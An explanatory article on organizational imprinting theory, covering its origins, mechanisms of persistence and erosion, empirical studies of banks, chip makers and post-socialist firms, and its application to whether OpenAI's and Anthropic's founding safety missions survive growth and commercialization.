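# Organizational imprinting: how founding conditions shape later conduct, with OpenAI and Anthropic as test cases

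## What organizational imprinting means

Organizational imprinting is the tendency of organizations to take on features of the surroundings, people and ideas present at their founding, and to keep those features long after conditions have changed. Such a feature, called an *imprint*, can be a legal structure, a way of hiring, a habit of making decisions or a sense of what the organization is for. Sociologists developed the idea in the 1960s to explain why organizations founded in the same period are so often alike. Management scholars have since applied it to banks, opera houses and technology start-ups.

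A sense of purpose is probably the hardest of these features to keep. Two developers of artificial intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic, are test cases for whether a purpose set down by a few founders can still govern a company with billions in revenue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit living on donors' pledges. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which cites a person familiar with what the company had told investors. Its rival Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies still profess a version of their founding purpose, and the theory of imprinting offers a way to ask whether that purpose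 affects their decisions.

### From goslings to organizations

The term "imprinting" comes from the study of animals. As Marquis (2019) recounts in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz found in the 1930s that goslings would follow either their mother or Lorenz himself, depending on whom they had met first after hatching. Even after a while in a box, away from both, they still went to the one they had met first.

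Arthur Stinchcombe, an American sociologist, made a comparable claim about organizations in a 1965 essay, "Social Structure and Organizations", to which later scholars attached the word imprinting. He argued that founders can use only the ways of organizing people available in their own time, which he called the social technology of the period. When a new form of organization becomes possible, people who have a use for it tend to found organizations of that type at around the same time. The form then stays roughly as it was, because it works and because people come to treat it as normal. The passage containing this argument was later reprinted as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986).

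American college fraternities show the pattern on a small scale. Most were founded in one of three waves. The first came in the 1840s, as liberal arts colleges in the North became more secular. The second began in the South in the later 1860s. The third ran from 1900 to 1920, when Black, Catholic and Jewish students set up fraternities that stressed opposition to discrimination. Stinchcombe observed that fraternities from each wave still reflected their founding period when he wrote. He made the same kind of comparison between industries.

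According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, conditions vary too much from place to place for a period to dictate its organizations, and what emerges depends on which resources the founders can obtain. Many new forms also fail early, so those available for study decades later are the survivors.

### The three parts of the definition

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave imprinting its usual definition in a 2013 review. By their definition, an organization is imprinted if it goes through a sensitive period, comes to reflect prominent features of its environment during that period, and keeps those features even after the environment changes significantly.

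A *sensitive period* is a short time of transition in which an organization is unusually open to outside influence. Founding is the obvious case, since a new organization has no routines yet and must decide everything for the first time. Imprinting depends on such periods, which makes it a narrower claim than "history matters". If an organization were equally open to influence throughout its life, its founding years would deserve no special attention.

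Organizations take on prominent features of their surroundings, such as the regulations in force, the state of the economy or the available technology, but they don't all take on the same ones. Two firms that start in the same city in the same year can therefore turn out different. Founders do much of the selecting, and some researchers also study them as a separate source of imprints. Marquis points to entrepreneurs whose business models and ways of treating employees lasted after they left the firm. A founding purpose is an imprint of this kind, though it reflects both the founders' own belief and what researchers, donors and the public were worried about at the time.

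Persistence despite change is the demanding condition. A feature that survives because it still pays is no evidence of imprinting, since a firm with no memory at all would adopt the same feature today. Stinchcombe's own example of the building trade shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Specialized crafts, subcontractors and craft unions took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution, and the arrangement has lasted. Stinchcombe's explanation was that it suits the problems of building, and also that tradition and vested interests hold it in place. Strictly speaking, only the part that tradition and vested interests explain is an imprint. (Why founding features should last at all is a question with several competing answers.)

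The same difficulty arises with AI companies. When a reputation for safety helps a lab recruit researchers and win customers, the lab's attachment to safety could be an imprint or just good business. An observer can tell which only when safety works against the lab's interests.

### Path dependence and cohort effects

Scholars often run imprinting together with two other accounts of how the past matters, and Marquis tries to pull them apart.

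*Path dependence* means that later events lock in an early choice. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. People learned to type on it, which led manufacturers to keep building it, which led more people to learn it, until a better layout had little chance. On this account, the starting point matters little and could have been close to random, because the lock-in comes from repetition and strengthens over time. In imprinting, by contrast, the initial conditions matter a great deal, and their influence afterwards holds steady or declines.

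But the keyboard story is disputed. Typewriter arms were slow to fall back and jammed when a typist went too fast, and inventors chose the layout to keep them from colliding. If that is right, QWERTY reflects the technical limits of its founding period, so it looks like an imprint that path dependence then reinforced. The victory of VHS over Sony's Betamax, another popular example, was not an accident either, because Matsushita had secured an agreement with the major Hollywood studios. Marquis accepts that many historical effects begin with imprinting and then reinforce themselves.

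A *cohort effect* is a similarity among organizations of the same age that comes from going through the same events, both at their founding and since. Chinese organizations founded from 1949 to 1979, before the market reforms, promote people by different rules from those founded from 1980 to 1994, and Marquis treats the two groups as cohorts. A researcher who studies imprinting could explain the same example as imprinting. The two would disagree about whether the promotion rules were set at the founding or developed over decades of shared experience.

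The three accounts lead to different expectations about a present-day company. Suppose an AI lab is unusually cautious about releasing its models. If the caution is an imprint, it should date back to the founding, and labs of similar age with different founders should differ in how cautious they are. If it is path-dependent, it should have grown over time, perhaps because cautious staff and customers gathered at the lab and then asked for more caution. If it is a cohort effect, labs of the same age should share it, largely regardless of what their founders believed. With only two labs to compare, these expectations can suggest what to look for, but they can't serve as a statistical test.

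Marquis and Qiao (2025), in *History Matters for Organizations*, put these ideas into a common framework. They divide the past into "junctures", short periods in which structures, routines and cultures form, and longer, calmer periods in which a juncture's influence may strengthen, hold or weaken. Combining the two stages gives six types of historical influence, including imprinting, path dependence, the cohort effect, "inertial decay" and "dissipation". The framework is useful because it treats fading as a normal outcome. A founders' purpose can shape a company's first years and be gone by the tenth, and an account of the company should record both.

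### New imprints over old ones

Sensitive periods can also occur after founding. Marquis names key transitions, such as going public or changing the main line of business. A merger also fits the description, since managers must again settle who decides what.

A later imprint can add to an earlier one without erasing it, as happened at the German optics firm Zeiss. Carl Zeiss founded the firm in 1846 and insisted on high precision. Twenty years later the physicist Ernst Abbe joined, and the firm switched from designing microscopes by trial and error to designing them from theory. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (2025), a study of the company's archives, traces lasting features of the firm to both men. An imprint can also carry forward without powerful individuals. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed how the remaining members of a social venture developed its original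 imprint among themselves after the founders left early on.

If imprinting theory allows for later sensitive periods, it can explain any outcome, because researchers can attribute persistence to the first imprint and change to a second one. To guard against this, they should identify a sensitive period from events such as a stock market listing, a new legal form or a new line of business before they look at whether conduct changed.

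Both AI companies have recently been through such an event. OpenAI completed a legal reorganization in October 2025. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and opened 34% above the offering price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Effectively all the evidence so far about Anthropic's conduct under commercial pressure predates the listing.

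### The two labs

A group of engineers and researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015, with $1 billion committed by its funders. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015) gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a for-profit subsidiary followed in 2019, and since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI needs far more money now than it did at its founding, and in February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

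Anthropic has seven co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. Both had worked at OpenAI, according to the news report *Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic has never been a nonprofit. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current statement of purpose, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed to sell shares, refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

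A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference this makes with Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The PBC form is meant to free directors from having to accept such an offer. It does not specify how much weight the public benefit should get, and other experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit.

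### Words, control and conduct

A lab's *safety mission* is its stated founding purpose of developing advanced AI safely and for humanity's benefit. The claim that this mission has survived can mean three things.

Imprinting can mean that an organization's founding words have survived. This is the easiest thing to check but the weakest evidence, because keeping words takes little effort. Even so, the wording sometimes changes. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's announcement on the day it was made. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but the phrase on OpenAI's site now ends at "as possible".

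It can mean that control has survived, so that people whose task is to protect the mission can still overrule those with a financial interest. These *mission guardians* are directors or trustees whom the investors do not choose. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, although it held only 26% of the shares when the reorganization closed. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Google had no comparable safeguard for "Don't Be Evil", the motto it featured in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

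Finally, it can mean that conduct has survived, so that the company still acts on the purpose even when that means giving up money, speed or a customer. Such decisions, or *costly choices*, are the evidence for this. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Any of the three can persist without the others. Guardians can keep their powers and never use them. A company with no guardians can also behave well because its founders are still in charge and hold the same beliefs they started with, but that conduct may not outlast them. This second possibility is realistic at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees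 together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but the wording of a document for investors doesn't show what the company would do.

Three separate questions therefore apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic: what their documents commit them to, who can enforce those commitments, and what they chose when safety cost money. Evidence about who stayed at each lab, who left, and how outsiders rate the two against their competitors helps mainly with the third question, where the companies' own statements are least useful.

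## Why founding traits might last or wear away

An imprint needs something to sustain it once the conditions that produced it have gone, and sociologists have proposed several mechanisms that could do this. They and other scholars have also described forces that wear a founding purpose away, and Philip Selznick wrote about both.

### Three reasons to keep an old structure

Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an organization might keep the structure it started with. The structure may still be the best one for the job. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may preserve it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it survives without being better than the alternatives.

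As in the building trade, a trait is an imprint only if tradition, interests or ideology preserve it. Weak competition only allows an organization to stay as it is. A monopoly or a richly endowed university can keep an outdated structure for decades because no rival replaces it. AI labs competing for the same customers have little of this protection, although investors who tolerate years of losses may provide some.

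### Structural inertia

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that competition favors organizations that change little. Customers, investors and regulators prefer to deal with an organization that performs reliably and can account for what it did with their money. To do both, it has to reproduce the same roles, rules and procedures from day to day, which also makes them hard to change. Organizations that don't do this fail more often, so the survivors tend to be those that resist change.

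*Structural inertia* means that an organization's core features tend to resist change and that changing them is dangerous. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) diagram of the theory, standard routines and institutionalization make a structure reproducible, and this reproducibility produces inertia. Age and size also increase inertia. A later formal version, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, derives that median inertia in a cohort of organizations should rise over time. Selection favors inertia more strongly when people are worse at predicting the effects of a change.

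This theory is about which organizations survive, and managers' intentions play little part in it. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, distinguish such "natural selection" views from "strategic choice" views, which give managers more say over what happens. If strategic choice views are right, a mission may last simply because the people in charge keep choosing it.

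Hannan and Freeman didn't claim that everything about an organization resists change. Their example was a university, which replaces its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily hard to switch from liberal arts to vocational training. The curriculum defines what kind of university it is and determines which departments get resources. They ranked four core features, here from the hardest to change to the easiest:

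1. the mission;
2. the form of authority, including what members give the organization and get from it;
3. the core technology, including employees' skills;
4. the marketing strategy, meaning how the organization deals with outsiders.

If the ranking is right, an AI lab is likely to change its products, and even its legal structure, before it changes its safety mission. But Hannan and Freeman used "mission" to mean the stated goals with which an organization wins legitimacy and support. The ranking therefore doesn't rule out a company keeping its stated goals but no longer acting on them.

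Changing a core feature of an organization is usually considered dangerous for technical reasons: it disrupts routines, costs money and takes attention away from opportunities. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, add that a change can violate what employees and outsiders take the organization to be, which confuses them and often makes them angry. They tested this on Silicon Valley start-ups and found that changing the founders' model of employment raised the *hazard* of failure, the rate at which surviving firms fail.

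Hannan later returned to the theory with Pólos and Carroll, and in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003) they called the ranking's restriction to four features unfounded. By then researchers had treated a very wide variety of features as core. They proposed looking instead at how much else has to change when one thing does. When a unit changes its rules, the units under it may breach the new ones. Those units adjust, and their adjustments cause further breaches elsewhere. General Motors went through such a cascade after it reorganized in 1920. Its longtime head Alfred Sloan later described how the new division of powers forced changes in product policy, coordination and finance.

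Two properties determine how long a cascade lasts: intricacy (how much units depend on one another) and "viscosity" (how long a typical unit takes to respond). During a cascade, an organization misses opportunities, its resources shrink, and its risk of failure rises.

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll modeled formal rules and left culture out, but the idea can be extended to a mission. If a lab's safety mission determines whom it hires, which tests a model must pass before release, and who can stop a release, dropping the mission would mean rebuilding much of the company. But if the mission appears only in public statements, managers can ignore it without changing anything else.

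### Values, routines and people

Inertia theory explains why change is difficult, but not why anyone would want to keep a mission. Selznick's answer, in *Leadership in Administration* (1957), was *institutionalization*, the process by which an organization that began as just a tool for a task becomes infused with value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Its members come to care about it for its own sake and would refuse to swap it for a more efficient tool.

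Scott (1987) reviewed the work of later institutional theorists in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* and found that they used the word in quite different senses. He also stressed that institutions outside an organization shape its goals, and named the state and the professions as the main actors. This complicates any claim about imprinting, because if AI researchers as a profession come to expect safety testing, a lab may keep doing it regardless of what its founders believed.

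Values can also last without the people who first held them. Levitt and March (1988) argued that organizations turn lessons from their past into routines, and that these routines can survive considerable turnover. They counted beliefs and codes as routines, along with formal procedures. A safety review may therefore continue after everyone who designed it has left, as long as new staff learn to run it and managers let them.

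Hiring and turnover can also preserve a mission. An organization known for a purpose attracts applicants who share it, managers pick the ones who seem to fit, and some of the misfits quit. Sheridan (1992), in *Organizational Culture and Employee Retention*, provides some evidence for the last step. The study followed, over six years, 904 college graduates hired by six public accounting firms. Differences in the firms' cultural values significantly affected how quickly recruits left voluntarily. Culture also affected how closely retention was related to job performance. But because the study compared firms, it doesn't show that the people who left were the ones who disagreed with their firm's values.

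### How a purpose wears away

The oldest theory of erosion is *goal displacement*, in which an organization's own survival and growth replace the purpose it was founded to serve. Robert Michels described it in 1911 in a study of European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. The party needed funds, newspapers and full-time officials to pursue socialism. The officials then depended on the party for their living and standing, and they grew wary of anything radical enough to endanger the party.

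Selznick found a related process at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency founded in 1933 to develop a poor river valley. To win local acceptance, the agency let established farming interests help run its agricultural program. It gained their support, but they steered the program towards better-off farmers and away from some of the agency's original aims.

Selznick's two ideas conflict, because people who value an organization for its own sake may defend its purpose or may defend the organization at the expense of that purpose. AI labs are especially exposed to this conflict because a common argument for having a safety-minded lab is that somebody careful should be at the frontier. Staff who believe this can treat almost any compromise that keeps the lab ahead as serving the mission.

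*Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) formally models the attachment to survival in charitable foundations. A board that cares only about the foundation's social purpose keeps it open as long as the social value of continuing is at least zero. If board members also enjoy the control, jobs or prestige, they add that private benefit to the social value, so a benefit worth 5 leads them to keep running a foundation that does harm worth up to 5. Founders can prevent this by fixing a closing date.

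Binding successors can also help. In one version of the model, an early manager puts in effort that has value only if the foundation survives. If a later board has a 60% chance of keeping it open, the manager puts in only 60% of the effort they would under a permanent charter. In some cases the extra effort under a permanent charter is worth more than the occasional waste of staying open too long, but the model doesn't establish which matters more in general.

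In *resource dependence* theory, the pressure comes from outside the organization. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organizations respond to those who supply what they need. A supplier has most influence when the resource is important, the supplier can decide freely who gets it, and there are few other sources. Managers try to reduce their dependence, for instance by finding a second supplier. A lab depends on chips, computing capacity and a small pool of researchers as well as money. Dependence can also support a mission, because managers have to take safety into account if the researchers they can't replace care about it.

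The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term *amoral drift* for a process specific to companies with shareholders. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, this drift can happen even when shareholders aren't selfish, as long as they care about harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

Suppose a company refuses to pollute and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. Someone who owns 100 of the company's billion shares gains $1,000 by selling, and knows that refusing would almost certainly not stop the takeover. So this shareholder sells, and so do most of the others, even if they would all have preferred the company to stay clean. A board that wants to remain in charge anticipates this and adopts the dirtier, more profitable strategy itself. Even without a bidder, many directors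 try to maximize shareholder value because they believe they have a legal duty to do so.

Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could stop the drift by writing the commitment into the company's charter, issuing shares with unequal voting rights, or entrenching a board like that of a charitable foundation. These measures all take power away from ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* objects that they may target the wrong people in AI, where employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits can also press for profit.

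### When the mission starts to cost money

These theories predict different conduct when a company must sacrifice a lot to keep its mission, but all of them are compatible with the company keeping it when the sacrifice is small.

| Theory | What to expect when the mission costs money |
|---|---|
| Structural inertia | The company keeps the mission and bears the cost, or changes it and suffers visible disruption. |
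| Institutionalization | Leaders and staff defend the mission even at a loss, and object openly to breaches. |
| Selective hiring and leaving | Conduct holds for as long as most recruits share the purpose. |
| Goal displacement | Leaders keep the mission's wording and reinterpret it so that the company's growth counts as serving it. |
| Resource dependence | The company gives way to suppliers it can't replace and resists the others. |
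| Amoral drift | The board chooses profit, most readily where shareholders hold the votes. |

The pace of change can also help distinguish inertia from *mission drift*, a gradual move away from the founding purpose, usually towards revenue. Inertia theorists would expect long stability and an occasional wrenching break, with resignations and conflict. Mission drift looks more like a series of small concessions, each made for a sensible reason, so an observer who checks only for a dramatic break will miss it.

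Some of these expectations can hold at once. For example, inertia could preserve a lab's stated goals while dependence on investors changes its conduct. A single costly choice proves little, because a company may turn down one deal to protect a reputation that is worth more, but a series of such choices is better evidence.

If organizational inertia grows with age, Anthropic, at five years old, and OpenAI, at eleven, should not have much of it yet. Theorists who expect their founding traits to last would then have to rely more on values and people to explain why, but fast-growing companies bring in new people all the time.

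### How a culture passes to new staff

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll began studying this problem with a computer simulation in 1991 and later extended the work in a book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006). Most research on how organizations keep a culture had looked at socialization, the ways newcomers learn what others expect of them. Harrison and Carroll wanted to know what happens when people also keep joining and leaving.

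Each simulated employee has a level of enculturation, a measure of how far that person has taken on the organization's culture. Three processes change the mix of levels across the organization. First, it hires people, with more or less care about whether they already fit. Managers and co-workers then socialize them, which changes their levels. Finally, some people leave, and those who fit badly may be more likely to do so, which Harrison and Carroll call alienation. In the simulation, they could vary the growth rate, the care taken in hiring, the strength and source of socialization, the rate of turnover and the degree of alienation.

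The model's general finding was that arrivals, departures and growth are central to shaping a culture, and that studying socialization alone is misleading. LaPlante (2006), describing how the model applies to mergers, reports that careful hiring, socialization by management and alienation had the strongest effects. High turnover can therefore strengthen a culture if the people who leave are the ones who never fitted in.

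Growth tends to work against a shared culture. *Come Together*, which used the same type of model to study two firms after an acquisition, found that their cultures merged more slowly when the combined firm was growing and faster when it was shrinking. They also merged faster when the buyer was much larger than the firm it bought. But cultures recovered from the merger faster in firms whose size stayed the same than in growing or shrinking ones.

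Who influences whom in an organization may change less than who works there. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* describes a further simulation, in which every member could influence every other and each tie changed with how alike the two people were. The pattern of influence stayed fairly stable as members came and went.

All of these results come from simulated organizations. Carroll told LaPlante that advice drawn from the model should be treated with caution because it depends on specific assumptions. The simulations can show that an outcome is possible and what would produce it, but not how strong each process is at a real company.

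### A worked example of dilution

A much simpler calculation shows why growth worries people who care about a founding mission. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Let *m* be the share of staff who are committed to the mission. Each year a fraction *q* of the staff leave, committed or not, and the total number grows by a fraction *g*. The company must therefore hire enough people to replace the leavers and to grow, which comes to *g* + *q* times its starting size. A share *b* of the recruits are committed. Next year's share is:

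*m*(next year) = [(1 − *q*)*m* + (*g* + *q*)*b*] / (1 + *g*)

For example, a company might start with 1,000 people, 900 of them committed (*m* = 0.9). Each year it doubles in size (*g* = 1) and loses 10% of its staff (*q* = 0.1), and 40% of its recruits are committed (*b* = 0.4). In the first year, 90 committed people leave and 810 stay. The company hires 1,100 people, 440 of them committed, so it now has 1,250 committed people among 2,000, or about 0.63. A year later the share is about 0.50, even though nobody has changed their mind or driven the committed staff out.

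Subtracting *b* from both sides of the equation shows where this leads:

*m*(next year) − *b* = [(1 − *q*) / (1 + *g*)] × (*m* − *b*)

Each year, the gap between the current staff and the recruits is multiplied by the same factor. In the example that factor is 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, so more than half the gap disappears every year. If the company stopped growing, the factor would be 0.9, and the gap would take between six and seven years to halve. Either way, *m* tends to *b* as long as some new people keep arriving. Growth affects how quickly this happens but not the end point, so a company that hires only believers can double every year without diluting its mission.

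Socialization can reduce this decline. If half of the uncommitted recruits become committed soon after they join, the effective value of *b* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and *m* falls to 0.79 after one year and eventually to 0.7. If socialization is slower and continues throughout people's time at the company, growth affects the level at which *m* settles as well as how quickly it gets there, because a large share of a fast-growing company's staff are always recent recruits who have had little time to become committed.

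Departures also matter when they are not random. The table shows the long-run share of staff who are committed, with *b* at 0.4 throughout. In the first two rows, 10% of staff leave each year. In the other two, one group leaves at 20% a year and the other at 5%.

| Assumption | No growth | Staff double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Random departures, no socialization | 40% | 40% |
| Each year, 10% of uncommitted staff become committed | 72% | 50% |
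| Uncommitted staff leave faster | 73% | 43% |
| Committed staff leave faster | 14% | 37% |

Socialization and selective leaving have a large effect on whether founding traits last at a stable company, but a much smaller one at a company that doubles every year, because recruits soon outnumber everyone else. A lab growing very fast can therefore do more for its mission through hiring than through training or persuading veterans to stay.

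The arithmetic gives every employee equal weight, but some have more influence than others. A few committed people at the top may keep a policy in place when most of the staff no longer care about it, and losing a few such people can matter more than hiring a thousand others. Senior staff may also be the most likely to leave. In a study of high-technology start-ups, Baron, Hannan and Burton found that turnover rose when leaders changed the company's employment model, and that departures were concentrated among the most senior employees.

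## Comparing organizations founded at different times and places

Harrison and Carroll's simulations show how a founding culture might last or fade. To find out whether real organizations keep their founding traits, researchers compare organizations that were founded under different conditions but later faced the same ones. If founding conditions have no lasting effect, organizations in the same business should be much alike. If they differ in the way their origins would predict, imprinting is one explanation, though rarely the only one.

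Stinchcombe made an early comparison of whole industries, using mid-twentieth-century US census figures and grouping industries by the period in which their typical form of organization arose. Farming and retail, which are older than the factory, still relied heavily on self-employed owners and their unpaid relatives. Industries from the early nineteenth century had moved work out of the household but employed fairly few clerks. Those from the railroad age had large clerical staffs, and the most recent ones filled many senior positions with trained professionals.

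But most of the individual firms were far younger than their industries. A shop that opened in 1945 either copied its structure from other shops or employed the owner's relatives because that suits a small shop. Later researchers therefore compared individual organizations, usually within one industry.

### Chip makers, company boards and banks

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Department of Defense was the largest American buyer of electronic parts such as semiconductors. It paid suppliers their costs plus a profit, to encourage them to experiment. Later the main buyers were private companies, which wanted low prices. *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change* (Kriauciunas and Kale, 2006) cites Warren Boeker's finding that firms founded in the defense period put their effort into research and development, while firms founded in the commercial period put more into efficient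 manufacturing and cost control.

In *Strategic Change* (1989), Boeker found that conditions at founding shape a firm's first strategy by helping to create an internal consensus around it. Later developments also affected how closely the firm kept to that strategy, including how long its founder stayed. The imprint was stronger when founders stayed longer. Anthropic's founders still run it, so if it is keeping its founding traits, it is doing so under the easiest conditions.

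Companies that enter the same industry in the same period can still differ widely. *The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences* compares four early semiconductor companies: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They behaved and performed very differently, mainly because they had different technical goals and different abilities to combine research with manufacturing. The case studies trace these differences to the firms' origins and to their circumstances on entering the industry. The effects lasted because the firms found it hard to change.

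Marquis applied the same reasoning in *The Pressure of the Past* (2003) to networks of companies, where two companies are linked if one person sits on both boards. Before air travel, directors could hardly attend regular meetings in a distant city, so companies mostly shared directors with their neighbors. Marquis found that long after flying had become routine, companies in American cities whose business communities formed before air travel still had more local links than companies in cities that developed later. Here the imprint belongs to a community, and newcomers can pick it up from the companies already there.

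The largest of these studies is about banks. Before 1978, American banks could do business only in their home state. Some states let a bank open branches anywhere within their borders, others restricted it to a single office, and others mixed the two rules. Deregulation then began to let banks buy others across state lines. Marquis and Zhi Huang, in *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010), asked whether the branching rules at a bank's founding affected how likely it was to acquire banks in other states.

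Marquis and Huang expected an effect because running scattered branches teaches a bank skills that also help it absorb another bank. Bank of America, based in San Francisco, opened branches in Los Angeles early on and built up a network of auditors, regular reporting, and common procedures for collecting debts and sorting checks to manage them. They called this kind of reuse "exaptation", a term from biology for a feature that developed for one purpose and later serves another.

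The study covered about 25,000 banks that existed between 1978 and 2001, with more than 200,000 observations, according to the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011). Banks founded in states that allowed statewide branching were over 43% more likely than other banks to make acquisitions after deregulation. This is a relative difference, so if 10 in every 1,000 of the other banks acquired a bank in a given year, a little over 14 in every 1,000 banks from branching states would have done so.

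Banks were also less likely to make acquisitions if, when they were founded, their state had poor roads and few cities, or its people distrusted large organizations. Marquis and Huang measured this distrust by the number of farms per head, membership of the Grange (a farmers' movement) and votes for Progressive candidates who had campaigned against big banks.

The 200,000 observations make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every bank founded in the same state at the same time shared a branching law, so the number of independent comparisons is much closer to the number of states. States that allowed branching may also have differed from the rest in other lasting ways. Marquis's *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, an earlier version of the research, controlled for contemporary conditions and still found the effect of branching. Banks founded in states with greater economic resources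 were also more likely to make acquisitions, so the branching law was not the only feature of a bank's home state that mattered.

The banks also show that an imprint can be hard to recognize from the outside, because they kept a capability but used it for something their founders could not legally have done. Similarly, an AI lab could build expertise in testing models because its founders feared accidents, and later use it mainly to win business from cautious customers. The expertise would still be an imprint, but it wouldn't mean the founders' purpose had survived.

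### Firms and founders formed under communism

The end of communism in Eastern Europe was a harsher test, because almost everything around a firm changed within a few years. Lithuania was part of the Soviet Union from 1940 to 1990, and its firms worked to state output quotas, with guaranteed buyers and little reason to care about cost or quality. After 1990 they had to compete for customers.

Kriauciunas and Kale sent questionnaires to 195 Lithuanian firms founded by 1986 that were still among the country's largest in 1998 or 1999. Sixty-seven firms replied between November 2000 and May 2001. Managers rated how well their firm had adapted each of six areas to a market economy: quality assurance, training, wages, marketing, technology and products. The ratings gave 303 usable observations.

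Kriauciunas and Kale could not measure the firms at their founding, so they inferred the imprint from managers' reasons for making changes after 1990. They took it as a sign of a strong "socialist market" imprint if quality, productivity and cost had not been important reasons. Changes made in response to legal requirements, management structure, employees or unions counted as a "socialist institutional" imprint.

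Firms with a stronger market imprint changed less successfully. An increase of one standard deviation in the imprint was associated with a drop of about 2.6 points out of 25 in the success score, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The institutional imprint had no statistically significant effect. Kriauciunas and Kale argue that old habits did less harm in dealing with institutions, which retained much of their socialist character, than in markets, which had changed quickly.

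The market imprint also had a smaller effect on firms that brought in know-how from Western Europe or North America. The study's coefficients imply that each extra point of market imprint reduced these firms' success by about 0.6 points, compared with about 2 points for firms that relied on their own know-how or brought it in from other formerly socialist countries. Western know-how did not reduce the effect of the institutional imprint in the same way.

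The study's weak point is its measurement. Managers rated their reasons for a change and its success in the same survey, years afterwards. Someone who changed a wage system to improve productivity is more likely to judge the result a success by market standards than someone who did it to satisfy a union, regardless of what the firm was like in 1960. When managers skipped a question, Kriauciunas and Kale usually filled in a 1, the lowest score. A 1 meant failure on the success scale, but on the market scale, where they reversed the scores, it could have meant a strong imprint. Skipped questions may therefore have produced some of the relationship between the two scales.

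Ten of the 67 firms were founded before 1940 and so had not started under socialism. Kriauciunas and Kale argued that nationalization had imprinted these firms again, and found that they generally didn't differ from the others in how well they changed. This fits the idea of a second sensitive period, but it would also fit a simpler account in which decades of operating under socialism mattered and the founding didn't. Ten firms are too few to show which explanation is right.

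The broader pattern has some support elsewhere. Shinkle and Kriauciunas (2012), in *The impact of current and founding institutions on strength of competitive aspirations*, studied how strongly Central European firms aimed to compete and found that the institutions in place at a firm's founding dampened its adaptation to the current ones. An imprint can also be strong in one part of a firm and absent in another. Kriauciunas and Kale cite Kogut and Zander (2000), who found that firms from socialist and market economies dealt with customers very differently but had similar technological capabilities.

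In China, the imprint was on the founders themselves. Between 20% and 25% of the country's private entrepreneurs are Communist Party members, and most of these joined before starting their businesses, according to LSE Business Review's *The paradox of communist entrepreneurs in China* (2018). Many had learned from the party that foreign capitalism was an enemy. In *Waking from Mao's Dream* (2018), Marquis and Qiao used data on Chinese private entrepreneurs from 1993 to 2012 to test whether this teaching still affected their firms.

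Marquis and Qiao found that Chinese firms with Communist founders were less inclined to take foreign investment or sell abroad, even though the government had been opening up the economy since 1978. But the effect was weaker among founders who dealt directly with the government, whether the contact was welcome, such as a seat on a political council, or unwelcome, such as officials seizing some of the firm's profits. The researchers argue that the government promoted foreign business mainly through such contacts, without announcing a change of doctrine, and that founders who identified with the party got the new message from the same source as the old one. Marquis and Qiao (2020) later published a ten-page correction to the article, so estimates of how large these effects were should come from the corrected version.

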